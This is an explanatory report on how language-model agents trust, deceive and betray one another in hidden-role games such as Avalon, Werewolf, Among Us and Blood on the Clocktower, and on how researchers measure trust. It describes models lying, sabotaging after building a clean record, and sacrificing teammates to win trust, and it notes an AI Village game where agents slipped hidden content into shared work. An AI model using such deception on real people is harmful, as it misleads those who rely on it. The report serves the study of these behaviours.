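# Trust and betrayal among language-model agents in hidden-role team games

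## What are hidden-role team games, and what do trust and betrayal mean in them?

In a hidden-role team game, players belong to opposing teams and most of them do not know who is on which team. Hobbyists call the genre social deduction. The best-known example is Mafia, which Dmitry Davidoff invented in 1986; Werewolf is the same game with a different story. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formally defines these as games in which players are randomly split into two teams, one team's gain is the other's loss, and all members of one team know who is on which team, while the other team does not. The informed team is usually smaller, and its members are the traitors, who win by passing as loyal. The uninformed majority are the loyal players, who win by working together and so must decide whom to work with.

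Since 2023, researchers have had language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play hidden-role games. The experimenter knows every role and can check afterwards whether a player relied on the right players, which is seldom possible outside a game. Two claims about these models have some intuitive appeal. One is that more capable models trust less because they choose more carefully whom to trust. The other is that how accurately models trust, and how well cooperation recovers after a betrayal, matter more than how much they trust. Both claims depend on what counts as trust and betrayal, which is easiest to define in a particular game.

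### Five-player Avalon

*The Resistance: Avalon*, usually called Avalon, is a card game for five to ten players. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes the five-player version, which has three loyal players and two traitors. The traitors know each other, but among the loyal players only Merlin knows who the traitors are. Merlin has to hide this knowledge because, if the loyal side wins, a traitor called the Assassin gets to guess which player is Merlin. If the guess is correct, the traitors win instead.

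The game lasts at most five missions. A leader proposes a team, the players talk, and all five then vote at once and in public. If a majority approves, each team member secretly plays a Success or Fail card. Loyal players must play Success, but traitors may play either. A single Fail card makes the mission fail. The players learn how many Fail cards were played, but never who played them. The first side to win three missions wins the game, subject to the Assassin's guess.

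In the game described in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026), the five missions take teams of two, three, two, three and three players. The loyal side needs three successes and only two missions take a team of two, so it must win at least one mission with a team of three. Since there are exactly three loyal players, that team must contain either all of them or a traitor who chooses not to sabotage. Trusting only one reliable partner is therefore not enough for a loyal player to win.

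Loyal players also can't protect themselves by rejecting every team. When a majority rejects a team, the next player becomes leader and proposes another, and the traitors win if five proposals in a row are rejected. Dized's *The Resistance*, an online rulebook, lists the same condition. The research versions used by Ellawela, by Carminati and colleagues, and by Light, Cai and colleagues (2023) in *From Text to Tactic* instead let the fifth proposal through without a vote. Loyal players who keep rejecting teams then lose only their veto over that one team, not the game. Because rejection is less risky under this variant, voting behavior in one version may not carry over to the other.

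### The starting odds

In a five-player game with two traitors, a loyal player with no special knowledge starts with a 1/2 chance that any given other player is loyal. If that player leads the first mission and picks one partner at random, there is an even chance of having no traitor on the team.

If a loyal player picks two partners at random, the chance that both are loyal is 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/6. The chance is the same when a loyal player votes on a random pair that does not include them. A team of three that leaves out a loyal player must contain a traitor, because there are only two other loyal players.

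Mission results give loyal players limited evidence about who the traitors are. Light and colleagues wrote a simple rule-based loyal player that starts by treating every possible line-up as equally likely, then eliminates those that a mission result rules out. Suppose this player is in a five-player game with two traitors and stays at home while two others go on a mission, and one Fail card appears. Six pairs of traitors were possible among the other four players, and the result rules out only the pair who also stayed at home. If the remaining five pairs are equally likely, each member of the failed team is loyal with probability 2/5, and each of the two who stayed behind with probability 3/5. But if traitors always sabotage, two traitors on the team would have produced two Fail cards, so that pair is ruled out too, and each of the four is loyal with probability 1/2, the same as before the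 mission. The right conclusion from a failure therefore depends on a guess about how traitors behave. A success is even weaker evidence, because a traitor can play Success to earn a place on a later team.

Carminati and colleagues computed how often the loyal side wins under optimal play. With five players and no special roles, it wins 3 games in 10. With Merlin it wins 2 in 3, the same rate as if it won the missions in every game and the Assassin then guessed at random among three people. The loyal side could always win if the roles were public, so its losses are due entirely to not knowing them. These figures are benchmarks rather than forecasts for ordinary play. They assume that loyal players can exchange private messages and that the traitors know the loyal side's strategy in advance, and the best strategies may look more like cryptographic protocols than conversation.

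Other games change where the evidence comes from. In Werewolf, the traitors secretly kill a player each night and everyone votes to eliminate a suspect each day, so there are no mission results to reason from. In Secret Hitler, according to *The Rules of Secret Hitler*, an elected pair enacts a policy from a hidden draw of tiles, and the traitors can also win by getting their teammate Hitler elected late in the game. In Blood on the Clocktower, every player has a unique character, some of the information players receive is false, and dead players can still talk and keep one vote, as its designer explains in *Behind the Curtain #4* (Medway, 2024).

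### How a language model takes a seat

A language model takes in and produces text, so a program has to connect it to the game. The method Light and colleagues used in 2023 is still recognisable in later work. Whenever a player must act, the program sends the model the rules, the player's secret role and any private knowledge, a summary of the game so far, the current discussion, and a request for a particular decision. A second model turns the reply into a legal move. The summary was necessary because five players speaking two sentences each per round could produce 5,000 words in a game, more than the models of 2023 could handle. In the basic version, the program passed on mission results but not who had voted for what, so a model could not later use a suspicious vote as evidence against a player.

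Ellawela's set-up gives players more information. Every player is OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and sees the mission history, the votes and the discussion. Players speak publicly in a fixed order, one or two sentences at a time. On missions, the program automatically plays Success for loyal players and prompts traitors to choose success or failure "strategically".

Players can be given memory within a game or between games. *The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) gives each player a structured record of suspicions, alliances and events, and includes it in the prompt at every turn. Between games, Ellawela has the program reveal all roles and asks each player for a short reflection on itself and every other player, which is included in the prompt at the start of the next game. The program deals the roles again for each game, so a player's previous role gives no information about its current team, though its habits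 in either role may still be informative.

Most set-ups also let the model think in private. The model may reason at length before it answers, or the program may ask for a private note along with each move, as *LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) does with a field for notes to oneself. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar field for private thoughts but warns against reading too much into it, because the prompt requested the text and it is distinct from the model's own chain of thought (the working it produces on the way to an answer). The paper leaves these notes out when it classifies behaviour. A private note that calls another player trustworthy is a clue to what the model will do, but the model commits itself when it votes.

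### Trust, betrayal and honest mistakes

Trust here means accepting a risk that depends on another player's conduct. A player shows it through acts such as choosing, following or not checking the other player. In Avalon, a leader trusts the people on the proposed team, and so does a voter who approves it. A player who says "I believe Alice" but votes against every team that includes her has expressed confidence without trusting her. The definition doesn't specify how sure the player is, since a leader has to name somebody and may pick the least suspect person. How to interpret such acts is a question of measurement.

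Trustworthiness is a property of the player being trusted. A player is trustworthy if relying on them is in fact safe. This depends mostly, but not entirely, on their role. A traitor who plays Success on the first mission has done exactly what the team relied on them to do, but is still unsafe to rely on for the third.

Betrayal is deliberately harming a player who has relied on you. If a traitor lies but is never put on a team, and nobody acts on the lies, that is deception without betrayal. A werewolf killing a villager at night may not be betrayal either, because the villager may never have trusted the werewolf. Sabotaging a mission is a clearer case of betrayal, because the team could set out only if other players had chosen or approved its members, or had at least let the leader's choice stand.

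An honest mistake can do the same harm as a betrayal, without the intent. Avalon is unusual in separating the two when a mission is resolved, because loyal players cannot play Fail and so only a traitor can make a mission fail. Loyal players can still make mistakes earlier, when a leader unknowingly picks a traitor or a voter persuades the others to reject a team with no traitors. In Secret Hitler, mistakes and betrayals are much harder to tell apart. The deck starts with 11 bad policy tiles and 6 good ones. The president draws three, discards one, and passes two to the chancellor, who enacts one of them. The opening draw is all bad about 24 percent of the time (11/17 × 10/16 × 9/15), and then even two loyal officials must enact a bad policy. A player who treats every bad policy as betrayal will regularly condemn loyal players.

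Language models can also make errors of their own, such as losing a detail in a summary or misunderstanding their role entirely. Olson and colleagues found that models with 20 billion parameters or fewer struggled to play the game in their study, to the point of announcing that they were traitors.

### Betrayal by assignment and by choice

In most of these games, the model playing the traitor did not choose the role. Ellawela's prompt tells ordinary traitors to sabotage missions and deceive the loyal players, and adds, when they speak, "Remember to deceive and create confusion while appearing trustworthy." Curvo's role prompts also instruct traitors to use deception. Because a model that complies is following instructions, its play is little evidence of whether it is disposed to betray anyone. Its play can still show how well it deceives and, where the prompt leaves the timing open, when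 it prefers to betray the others. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes a related objection to fictional scenarios in general, arguing that a model placed in one may be playing a deceptive character, with no real intent to make anybody believe something false.

Betrayal is better evidence of a player's disposition when the player chooses it. In Olson and colleagues' LieCraft, five players secretly decide before each mission whether to cooperate or defect, and those who defect learn what everyone else chose. Players choose freely, but the scoring favors defecting, which by the designers' calculation earns three to ten points more on average to compensate for the risk of exposure. Another worry is that a game is a "magic circle", a space where everyone knows that normal obligations lapse. Olson and colleagues try to weaken that effect by retelling the same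 game in settings such as hospital triage, insurance claims and parenting. This helps, but a prompt full of rules and point values still looks much like a game.

In Four Bridges, by Casey and colleagues, players have hidden roles that differ only in what each player knows. Nobody is told to deceive and there are no opposing teams, so it is a simpler experiment on deception between agents, not a hidden-role team game. Four players each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth 2 points to a player alone, 1 point each to two who share, and nothing to a larger group. The fourth is a death room, where a player loses a point. One player knows which rooms hold food and which is the death room, and can reach the maximum score either by keeping quiet or by warning the others and agreeing on who goes where. Since that player can be honest without losing points, a decision to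 lure someone into the death room is hard to attribute to the rules. Casey and colleagues also count some silence as deceptive. By the definition used here, silence alone is not betrayal when the others do not know that anyone has the information and so are not relying on being told.

### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play, all players are the same model; in cross-play, different models meet. Ellawela's and Curvo's experiments are self-play. Olson and colleagues draw five different models for each game, and Casey and colleagues use four. (In older work on game-playing algorithms, self-play often means training against copies of oneself, which is how Serrino and colleagues trained their Avalon program. Here it refers only to who is at the table.)

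The difference between self-play and cross-play affects almost any comparison between models. Suppose a newer model plays itself, and its loyal players approve fewer teams than an older model's did. The newer model may judge more carefully, or its traitors may lie more clumsily or sabotage earlier, which would make any loyal player more cautious. Self-play cannot separate these explanations, but cross-play can if the opposition stays the same. Casey and colleagues therefore pair each informed model with every opponent equally often. Self-play can also overstate how well a model coordinates, because copies of one model share habits and may cooperate easily. Mirakhor (2026), in a thesis on coordination and deception among agents, concludes that high self-play scores can hide poor coordination.

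Cross-play also has a weakness, which is that models write differently, so a player may suspect another whose style is unfamiliar, whether that other player is a teammate or an opponent.

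## How can we tell whether one agent trusts another?

There are three main ways to tell whether one player trusts another. A researcher can ask the player for its opinion of the other, ask it at fixed points in the game how likely each other player is to be a traitor, or watch what it does when misplaced trust would harm it. Only the third method observes trust as defined here, because trust means accepting a risk. But opinions and probability estimates are easier to collect, and they could substitute for observations of risky acts if the two agreed.

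### The investment game

The standard measure of trust that puts the truster's money at risk comes from an experiment on people in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995). Two strangers each start with $10. The first may send any part of it to the second, and the experimenters triple the amount sent. The second then decides how much to return. If the first player sends all $10, the second holds $40, and both end up better off if the second returns more than $10 and keeps more than $10. But the players are anonymous and meet only once, so the first can't rely on reputation, a contract or the threat of punishment to get any money back. A purely selfish second player would keep everything, and a first player who expected that would send nothing.

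According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching summary of the experiment, 30 of the 32 senders still sent some money. The average amount sent was $5.16, and five people sent all $10. On average, senders got back about 50 cents less than they had sent. Of the 28 receivers whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than their partner had sent.

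Berg and colleagues then showed a new group of players the first group's results. On average, the new senders sent only 20 cents more than the first senders, but they gained $1.10, whereas the first senders had lost 50 cents. By itself, the amount sent is therefore a poor guide to whether trust is well placed.

The amount sent in an investment game can reflect generosity as well as trust. To separate the two, researchers compare it with the amount sent in a dictator game, where the second player cannot send anything back. *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites a human study in which people sent $6.00 in the investment game and $3.60 in the dictator game. GPT-4, a model from 2023, sent $6.90 and $6.30. The difference, which is the part that depended on expecting a return, was $2.40 for people and $0.60 for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues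 interpret GPT-4's difference as a human-like expectation of a return, but GPT-4 sent about nine-tenths as much when no return was possible.

A different version of the game measures how sure a player has to be before relying on a partner. The player can choose a certain $10 for each of them or rely on the partner. If the partner proves reliable, both get $15. Otherwise the player gets $8 and the partner $22. The player states its threshold, the lowest probability p of a reliable partner at which it would take the risk. A player who cares only about its own average winnings should accept once 15p + 8(1 − p) is at least 10, which means a p of at least 2/7, or about 29 percent. A player with a threshold of 60 percent is more cautious than it needs to be to maximize those winnings. The amount sent in the ordinary game doesn't show this threshold, because a player may send little due to either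 a high threshold or a low opinion of the partner.

### Stated trust and costly trust

In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that report trust also act on it. They used conversations between two copies of the same model (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3). This setup is simpler than the games covered in this report because it has no teams or hidden roles.

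The researchers tried to build trust in three ways. In some conversations, one copy made small talk for three turns, sometimes with instructions to be funny, show empathy or offer compliments. In others, the researchers inserted a friendly exchange they had written. They also changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to tell one copy that the other was, for example, a long-time collaborator. They ran these prompts with and without small talk. Including all variants, they tested 24 treatments.

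After each treatment, Buyl and colleagues measured trust in three ways:

- **Questionnaire.** The model answered 18 questions that psychologists use to study close relationships. They cover how dependable and predictable the other party is, and how much faith the model has in it.
- **Investment.** The model played versions of the investment game with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. The money was imaginary, so these choices were costly only within the scenario.
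- **Persuasion.** The other copy argued against the model's usual answer to a contentious yes/no question or a comparison of two politicians. The argument was the same in every treatment, so a better argument could not explain a higher rate of persuasion.

Small talk moved these measures in different directions. Averaged over the three models, all eight kinds of small talk raised stated faith by 6.5 to 14.8 percentage points compared with no prior conversation. They also raised the persuasion rate on the yes/no questions by about 16 to 18 points. But seven of the eight lowered the share of a $1,000 budget that the models invested.

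Buyl and colleagues also ranked the 24 treatments on each measure and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Measures of the same kind tended to rank the treatments similarly. The two persuasion tests had a correlation of 0.88, and the three parts of the questionnaire had correlations with one another between 0.34 and 0.64. All nine correlations between the questionnaire and investment were negative, from −0.04 to −0.54, with the strongest between faith and the $1,000 investment. Correlations between the questionnaire and persuasion ranged from 0.13 to −0.34.

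These correlations compare treatments rather than agents. The treatments that raised stated faith the most tended to raise the $1,000 investment the least, but this doesn't show that a model that reports more trust than another will invest less. With only 24 treatments, just two of the 21 correlations between different kinds of measure would be significant at the 5 percent level. The study gives no support for using a questionnaire in place of a costly choice, but it is less clear that questionnaire answers and costly choices move in opposite directions.

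Buyl and colleagues suspect that stated trust partly reflects sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree. Persuasion could have the same problem as a measure of trust, since a model loses nothing by changing its answer about whether the moon has an atmosphere.

### Beliefs during a game

Some hidden-role experiments ask players privately, and repeatedly, how much they suspect one another. Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), in *WOLF*, do this after every public statement in an eight-player game of Werewolf with two werewolves. The other players rate the statement from 0 (full trust) to 1 (certain deception), while the speaker privately labels it honest or deceptive. The program then updates each listener's suspicion of the speaker:

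new suspicion = 0.7 × latest rating + 0.3 × old suspicion

Suppose a listener's suspicion of a speaker is 0.2. If the speaker's next statement is rated 0.9, suspicion rises to 0.69. If the statement after that is rated 0.2, suspicion falls to 0.35. Agarwal and colleagues say the smoothing is meant to prevent overreaction to single remarks, but with these weights the latest remark counts for more than everything before it. The scores used to measure suspicion also feed into players' later decisions.

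Over 100 games, average suspicion of werewolves rose from about 52 percent in the early rounds to 62 percent by the end, while suspicion of ordinary villagers stayed near 45 percent. This suggests that players slowly learn whom to distrust. But in the paper's end-of-game scores, villagers suspect werewolves less (46 percent) than the Seer (54 percent) or the Doctor (52 percent), who are both loyal. The paper also reports two different totals for the number of statements, 7,320 and 324. These inconsistencies make its results weak evidence of how well models identify traitors.

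*WOLF* scores a listener as accurate when their judgment of a statement matches the speaker's own label. Villagers labelled 107 of their 150 statements deceptive, often because they had hedged or held something back. A listener who judged one of those statements honest was therefore marked wrong, despite having trusted a loyal player. The speaker's role is a better standard than the speaker's label for measuring trust in a hidden-role game.

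Mirakhor uses that standard in AmongUs-X, a test based on the video game *Among Us*. Crewmates, the loyal players, do tasks around a spaceship while impostors, the traitors, try to kill them. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the surviving players talk and vote on whom to eject. Twice per meeting, before anyone speaks and just before the vote, every player gives a probability that each other player is an impostor. For models that expose their internal word probabilities, Mirakhor also compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as answers to whether a given player is the impostor. The study covers 21 models from seven families and 8,718 games, in self-play and cross-play.

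Mirakhor uses these answers to calculate how close crewmates' beliefs are to the true roles, and how much an impostor lowers crewmates' suspicion of it during a meeting. If average suspicion of an impostor rises from 0.3 to 0.4, its deception score is −0.1. In self-play, the average score was negative for all 21 models, so impostors typically left a meeting under more suspicion than when it began.

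An impostor can win by killing efficiently or running out the clock, without changing anyone's mind, so a rating based on wins may not reflect how well it deceives. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, proposed a rating of deceptive ability called Deception ELO, after the Elo ratings used in chess. Mirakhor compared win-based ratings with the belief measures across 20 models in cross-play. Crewmates' ratings had a correlation of 0.81 with their ability to identify impostors. Impostors' ratings had a correlation of only 0.22 with their deception scores, and of 0.47 with a score that combines kills and survival. Two other rating systems were no better at detecting deception.

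Mirakhor's conclusion that win-based ratings miss deception entirely is too strong. In the two set-ups with a single impostor, ratings correlated with deception at 0.36 and 0.48, about the same as with kills and survival. The deception score is also imperfect, because it compares suspicion after a meeting with suspicion before it, rather than with what suspicion would have been had the impostor stayed silent. If the evidence would have raised suspicion from 0.3 to 0.6 and a good alibi held it to 0.4, the alibi worked, but the score is −0.1. The program also checks claims against its own records and alerts listeners when it detects a lie, which makes deception harder than in ordinary conversation.

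Stated beliefs were well calibrated in cross-play: when players gave a 70 percent chance that someone was an impostor, it was true about 70 percent of the time. In self-play, the average gap between the stated probability and how often the prediction was true was larger, up to 0.18 for some models, and up to 0.42 for the "Yes" and "No" probabilities. Mirakhor attributes this to smaller samples, but each model made thousands of predictions, so chance alone would produce gaps of only a few hundredths. Players can also be well calibrated without being able to tell who is loyal. In five-player Avalon with two traitors, a loyal player could give every other player a 1/2 chance of being loyal throughout the game and be perfectly calibrated.

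### Why a cooperation rate is not a trust rate

Studies of language-model agents often report how frequently the agents cooperate, but that rate can't be treated as a measure of trust. In Avalon, loyal players have to play Success on missions, so their cooperation rate is 100 percent whatever they think of their teammates.

*Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking a partner's actions less often once that partner has proved cooperative. The paper uses a mathematical model of repeated two-player games. In each round, a player cooperates or defects, and must give up some of its payoff to learn what its partner did. The games have no hidden roles, and the players are simple fixed strategies rather than language models.

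A player using tit-for-tat, a strategy that copies the partner's previous move, has to check that move every round. In a 50-round game, two such players cooperate throughout, and each pays for 50 checks. Two players who check for the first three rounds, and then check each later round with probability 1/4, also cooperate throughout, but each checks only about 15 times on average (3 + 47/4). The cooperation rates are identical, so we can tell that the second pair trusts and the first doesn't only from the number of checks.

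An agent can also trust a teammate without cooperating. A crewmate in *Among Us* may vote as a teammate advises, without question, while neglecting the tasks that help its team win.

Counting checks can mislead, because some players have no use for the information. In the model, a player that always defects never checks its partner, since nothing it learned would change its next move. A missing check is therefore a sign of trust only if the result could have affected what the player did. The model also includes a strategy that cooperates until its partner has probably stopped checking, then defects for good. A patient traitor behaves similarly, and its early cooperation alone would not distinguish it from a loyal partner.

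### Measuring trust in a hidden-role game

Public statements are the least reliable measure of trust in games with traitors, because traitors have every reason to lie and some loyal players, such as Merlin, have reason to hide what they know. Private ratings largely avoid this problem for loyal players. Traitors' ratings mean something different, because traitors usually know which side everyone is on. A traitor who approves a team of loyal players usually knows they are loyal, so a trust rate that pools both sides mixes loyal players' judgments with traitors' knowledge.

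A loyal player's private probabilities can show how well it tells traitors from other loyal players, but not how it will act. Suppose two players reject the same Avalon team. One thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the team has no traitors, and would approve at 50 percent. The other puts the chance at 70 percent but would approve only at 80. The first player doubts the team, while the second sets a higher threshold. A researcher needs both beliefs and votes over many teams to tell these cases apart.

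The question put to an agent also has to match the decision it faces. AmongUs-X asks about one player at a time, which suits a vote to eject one person, but an Avalon team is safe only if all its members are loyal. At the start of a five-player game, multiplying two players' 1/2 chances of being loyal gives 1/4 for the pair. The true chance is 1/6, because if one is loyal, the other is less likely to be. Ratings of individuals can therefore make a team look safer than it is.

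A player's actions show what risks it will take, but often not why. In Avalon, voting for a team is better evidence of trust than proposing it, because a leader has to name somebody, while a voter can refuse. Even so, Merlin may approve a bad team to avoid attention, and where the rules punish repeated rejections, a loyal player may approve a team it doubts because four proposals have already failed.

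When checks are scarce, not checking someone doesn't necessarily show trust. The Seer in Werewolf can inspect only one player each night, so everyone else goes unchecked that night, including players the Seer doesn't trust. Experiments that let players pay for each check separately avoid this problem.

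## How do language-model players decide whom to trust?

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one of the first attempts to chart who trusts whom among language models in *Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games*. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, play all seven seats in Werewolf, and they made tables marking which players had expressed trust in which others. The tables for two five-day games show trust spreading as the days pass, with a few players later withdrawing it. Xu and colleagues concluded that the models trust "based on certain evidence rather than blindly following others". Two games are too few to show that, and the tables don't record what the evidence was or whether the trusted players were loyal. Later experiments are more informative on both points.

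### Conduct and claims

Some evidence in these games is much harder to fake than the rest. *CSP4SDG* (2025) describes a program that works out roles in Avalon and Mafia. Like the rule-based player that Light and colleagues wrote, it discards every line-up that a mission result rules out. If a player says "this team is clean", the program only raises the score of the line-ups in which that is true, and it gives even less weight to a vote for a team. Language-model players have to weigh the evidence themselves.

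Language-model players do respond to conduct, at least in simpler experiments. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026), agents played a cooperative game without traitors and could pay a coin to check a teammate's work. Relying on a wrong answer could be fatal. One teammate followed a script and was right in every game. Four of the six models tested made roughly 60 to 85 percent fewer checks than copies of themselves that remembered nothing from earlier games. GPT-5.1's checks, for instance, fell from 2.8 per game to 0.4. But the scripted teammate was not building up a good record to exploit later, as a patient traitor would.

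In Werewolf, which has no missions, players depend more on what others say. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how far accusations change a listener's mind. They showed 40 open-weight models 1,224 messages, taken from 200 games, in which one player suspected or accused another. Each model played a loyal player who had followed the game so far. It rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly on the village side) to +3 (strongly on the werewolves' side), read the message, and then reported how far its view of each had shifted, again from −3 to +3.

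A direct accusation from a loyal player raised suspicion of the accused by 0.98 on average, and one from a werewolf raised it by 0.74. Making an accusation also led others to trust the accuser more, by 0.51 if the accuser was loyal and 0.34 if the accuser was a werewolf.

When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by 0.94 if the accuser was loyal and 0.96 if the accuser was a werewolf. Yang and colleagues interpret this as models accepting accusations without considering that a trusted accuser may be lying. But listeners can't see roles, so a listener who trusts two accusers equally should believe them about equally, unless one of the messages reveals its author's role. If the models made a mistake, it was probably trusting the werewolf in the first place.

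The results for distrusted accusers are more worrying. A werewolf would usually rather accuse a villager than a fellow werewolf, so an accusation from a probable werewolf should make the accused look slightly more innocent. When a model distrusted an accuser who was in fact a werewolf, its suspicion of the accused still rose by 0.14 on average. Only the largest models, with 30 billion parameters or more, became less suspicious of the accused, by 0.12. These figures are based on stated beliefs, not votes, and the study left out the leading commercial models.

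Players also give weight to claims that fit together, which a traitor can arrange. Patel (2026), in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, ran 386 games of Blood on the Clocktower with copies of one model as the loyal team and copies of another as the traitors. In one game, GPT-6 Astra played the traitors against Claude Opus 5.5. The lead traitor, called the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a loyal character who learns who the traitors might be. Another traitor, who was just as useful to the team dead, offered to be accused by the Demon. The loyal players executed that traitor, and the Undertaker, a loyal character who learns the identity of executed players, truthfully confirmed the accusation. The Demon became the most trusted player at the table, and the traitors won.

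The loyal players had checked the Demon's claim against accurate evidence. But traitors know who their teammates are, so a traitor can make a correct accusation as easily as an Investigator can. A confirmed accusation therefore suggests loyalty only to the extent that traitors are unwilling to sacrifice one another.

In another of Patel's games, a traitor joined the players calling for the Demon's execution. She proposed that if the game continued afterward, the player claiming to be the Saint must have been lying and should die next. That player really was the Saint, and agreed to the test. The game was bound to continue because the traitor had the power to take over as Demon, and executing the Saint would make the traitors win immediately. Patel chose these games because the play was impressive, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens.

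Simply claiming to be consistent is worth even less. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) had models vote one another out of a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. The game has no secret teams, so it is not a hidden-role team game. In a sample game, all five remaining players argued that they should stay because they had been consistent or had kept their word. One noted that two rivals were using almost identical phrases and argued that they must be coordinating. One of those rivals had said openly that the two had agreed on a common standard. Three of the five players still voted against the accuser, and two of them complained that it was encouraging suspicion instead of judging conduct.

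### Reputation from earlier games

Players who meet repeatedly can also draw on earlier games. Ellawela ran 188 games of Avalon to test whether they do. In the main series, five copies of GPT-5.1 named Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 games in a row. Another 120 games, with five to ten players, compared players with and without memory of earlier games. The last 18 varied how long the model reasoned before acting.

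Players kept the same names throughout a series, but their roles changed. Those with memory started each game with their last three assessments of their own play and their accumulated observations about everyone else. They wrote these after learning the roles, so they could state outright that Bob had been a traitor.

Ellawela measured reputation by counting descriptive words in the notes. Players called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games where Bob was loyal and never after games where Bob was a traitor. The counts were 28 and 1 for Alice, and 16 and 1 for Eve. Players are loyal in three out of five games on average, so the ratio would be about 3 to 2 if roles made no difference. "Subtle" showed a weaker pattern. Players called Bob "subtle" 16 times as a traitor and 12 times as a loyal player, but they called Alice "subtle" 3 times as a traitor and 6 times as a loyal player.

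Ellawela concludes that the players' reputations depend on role, because the players have learned how each of the others behaves on either side. The notes can't establish this, because the players already knew the roles when they wrote them. A player who has just learned that Bob was loyal may describe his remarks as "straightforward", when the same remarks would have seemed "subtle" from a traitor. A better test would be to ask the players for their descriptions before revealing the roles.

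Players used their memories in discussion. A keyword search found 105 references to past behavior over the 50 games. In game 23, for instance, Eve preferred to start with Alice and Bob, "the pair that historically plays a bit more conservatively".

Players with better reputations were also chosen more often. Ellawela added up the favorable words each player had received by game 20. Alice (76) and Diana (63) had the most, and Bob (42) and Eve (29) had the fewest. Over the next 30 games, Alice and Diana together took 150 places on approved missions, 46 percent more than the 103 Bob and Eve took. Excluding the times players picked themselves, the gap was 38 percent.

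That difference in whom players relied on is substantial, but it comes from comparing only two players with two others. All five were the same model, so any lasting difference between them had to come from their memories, their names, their place at the table or luck. Luck could greatly affect the favorable-word count, because players were called "straightforward" almost only when they were loyal. GPT-5.1 may also pick some names more often than others. If it tends to pick Alice, she will appear on more teams in every part of the series, regardless of what is in the notes. Counting how often Alice is picked in the games without memory would help settle this.

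Within a game, players rely on early success as a cue for whom to trust. In the 18 games that varied reasoning effort, the model thought for an average of 7.5 seconds per decision at low effort, 37.5 at medium and 107 at high. In 9 of the 12 medium- and high-effort games (75 percent), traitors let early missions succeed and sabotaged later ones. In one game, Eve played Success on the first and third missions before sabotaging.

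Ellawela contrasts this with 36 percent at low effort (27 of 76 games), but that figure comes from other parts of the study. In the six low-effort games run for direct comparison, no traitors did this. In both comparisons, longer reasoning went with more patient traitors, but the exact size of the difference is uncertain, partly because these players also had memory. Once a traitor has won by waiting, every player can record it in their notes, so the six games in a series are not independent trials.

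### Is it rational to use reputation when roles change?

After each new deal, every other player again has a 1/2 chance of being loyal, so it is a mistake to choose Alice because she was loyal in the last three games.

Earlier games can still help a player interpret what Alice does next. Suppose Alice speaks plainly in 80 percent of games when loyal and in 40 percent when a traitor. If Alice speaks plainly in the current game, the chance that Alice is loyal rises from 1/2 to 2/3 (0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4)). If Alice is guarded, it falls to 1/4 (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6)). A newcomer who didn't know Alice's habits could not draw these conclusions from the same words. This method works only if Alice's habits differ by role and Alice has not noticed and changed them.

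Reputation could also be useful on the first mission, before anybody has done much. If Alice has a 1/2 chance of being a traitor and, as a traitor, sabotages the first mission only one time in five, the chance that Alice will make it fail is 1/2 × 1/5, or 10 percent. For a player who always sabotages immediately when a traitor, it is 50 percent. Eve's preference for a conservative pair could therefore be sensible, although a success would then be only weak evidence that Alice is loyal.

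A player who uses reputation well should trust Alice more in games where Alice behaves as usual for a loyal Alice, and less in other games. Ellawela's 46 percent figure doesn't show whether players did this, because it combines games in which Alice and Diana were loyal with games in which they were traitors. If a good reputation gets a player onto more teams whatever its role, the traitors benefit whenever that player is a traitor. Some players saw this problem. In game 35, Bob warned that "anchoring off past games can be a trap", and Eve suggested a new pair instead of the usual trusted one.

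Win rates are a more direct test of whether memory helps. Across Ellawela's games with five to ten players, the loyal side won 20 of 60 with memory and 12 of 60 without. The difference is small enough to be chance, and in five-player games the loyal side won 4 of 10 either way. Even if memory does help, reputation may not be the reason, since players also receive notes on how to improve their own play.

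### When clumsy work looks like sabotage

Outside hidden-role games, models are fairly good at judging from experience which peers are competent. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested whether models answering questions could identify a reliable peer from a record of past interactions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, most models did so more than 90 percent of the time. On GPQA, a much harder set of questions, two small models did so only 40 to 52.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

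In a hidden-role game, a poor record is harder to interpret, because a teammate who produces bad work may be incompetent or a traitor. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a game in the AI Village, a project in which AI agents share a group chat and each have their own computer and lasting memory. Twelve agents had to build a role-playing video game together. Every day each agent secretly rolled a die, and anyone who rolled a 1 became a saboteur for the day. Saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into the game unnoticed. The agents could call up to four meetings a day and vote to exclude a suspect until the next day.

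With a six-sided die, an average day would have two saboteurs, and any given agent would be innocent with probability 5/6. Accusers therefore needed fairly good evidence. But some of the older models made mistakes that more capable agents could take for sabotage. DeepSeek-V3.2 imagined a die roll that had not happened, and Gemini 2.5 bungled a code review. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was actually a saboteur, announced its plan in the group chat.

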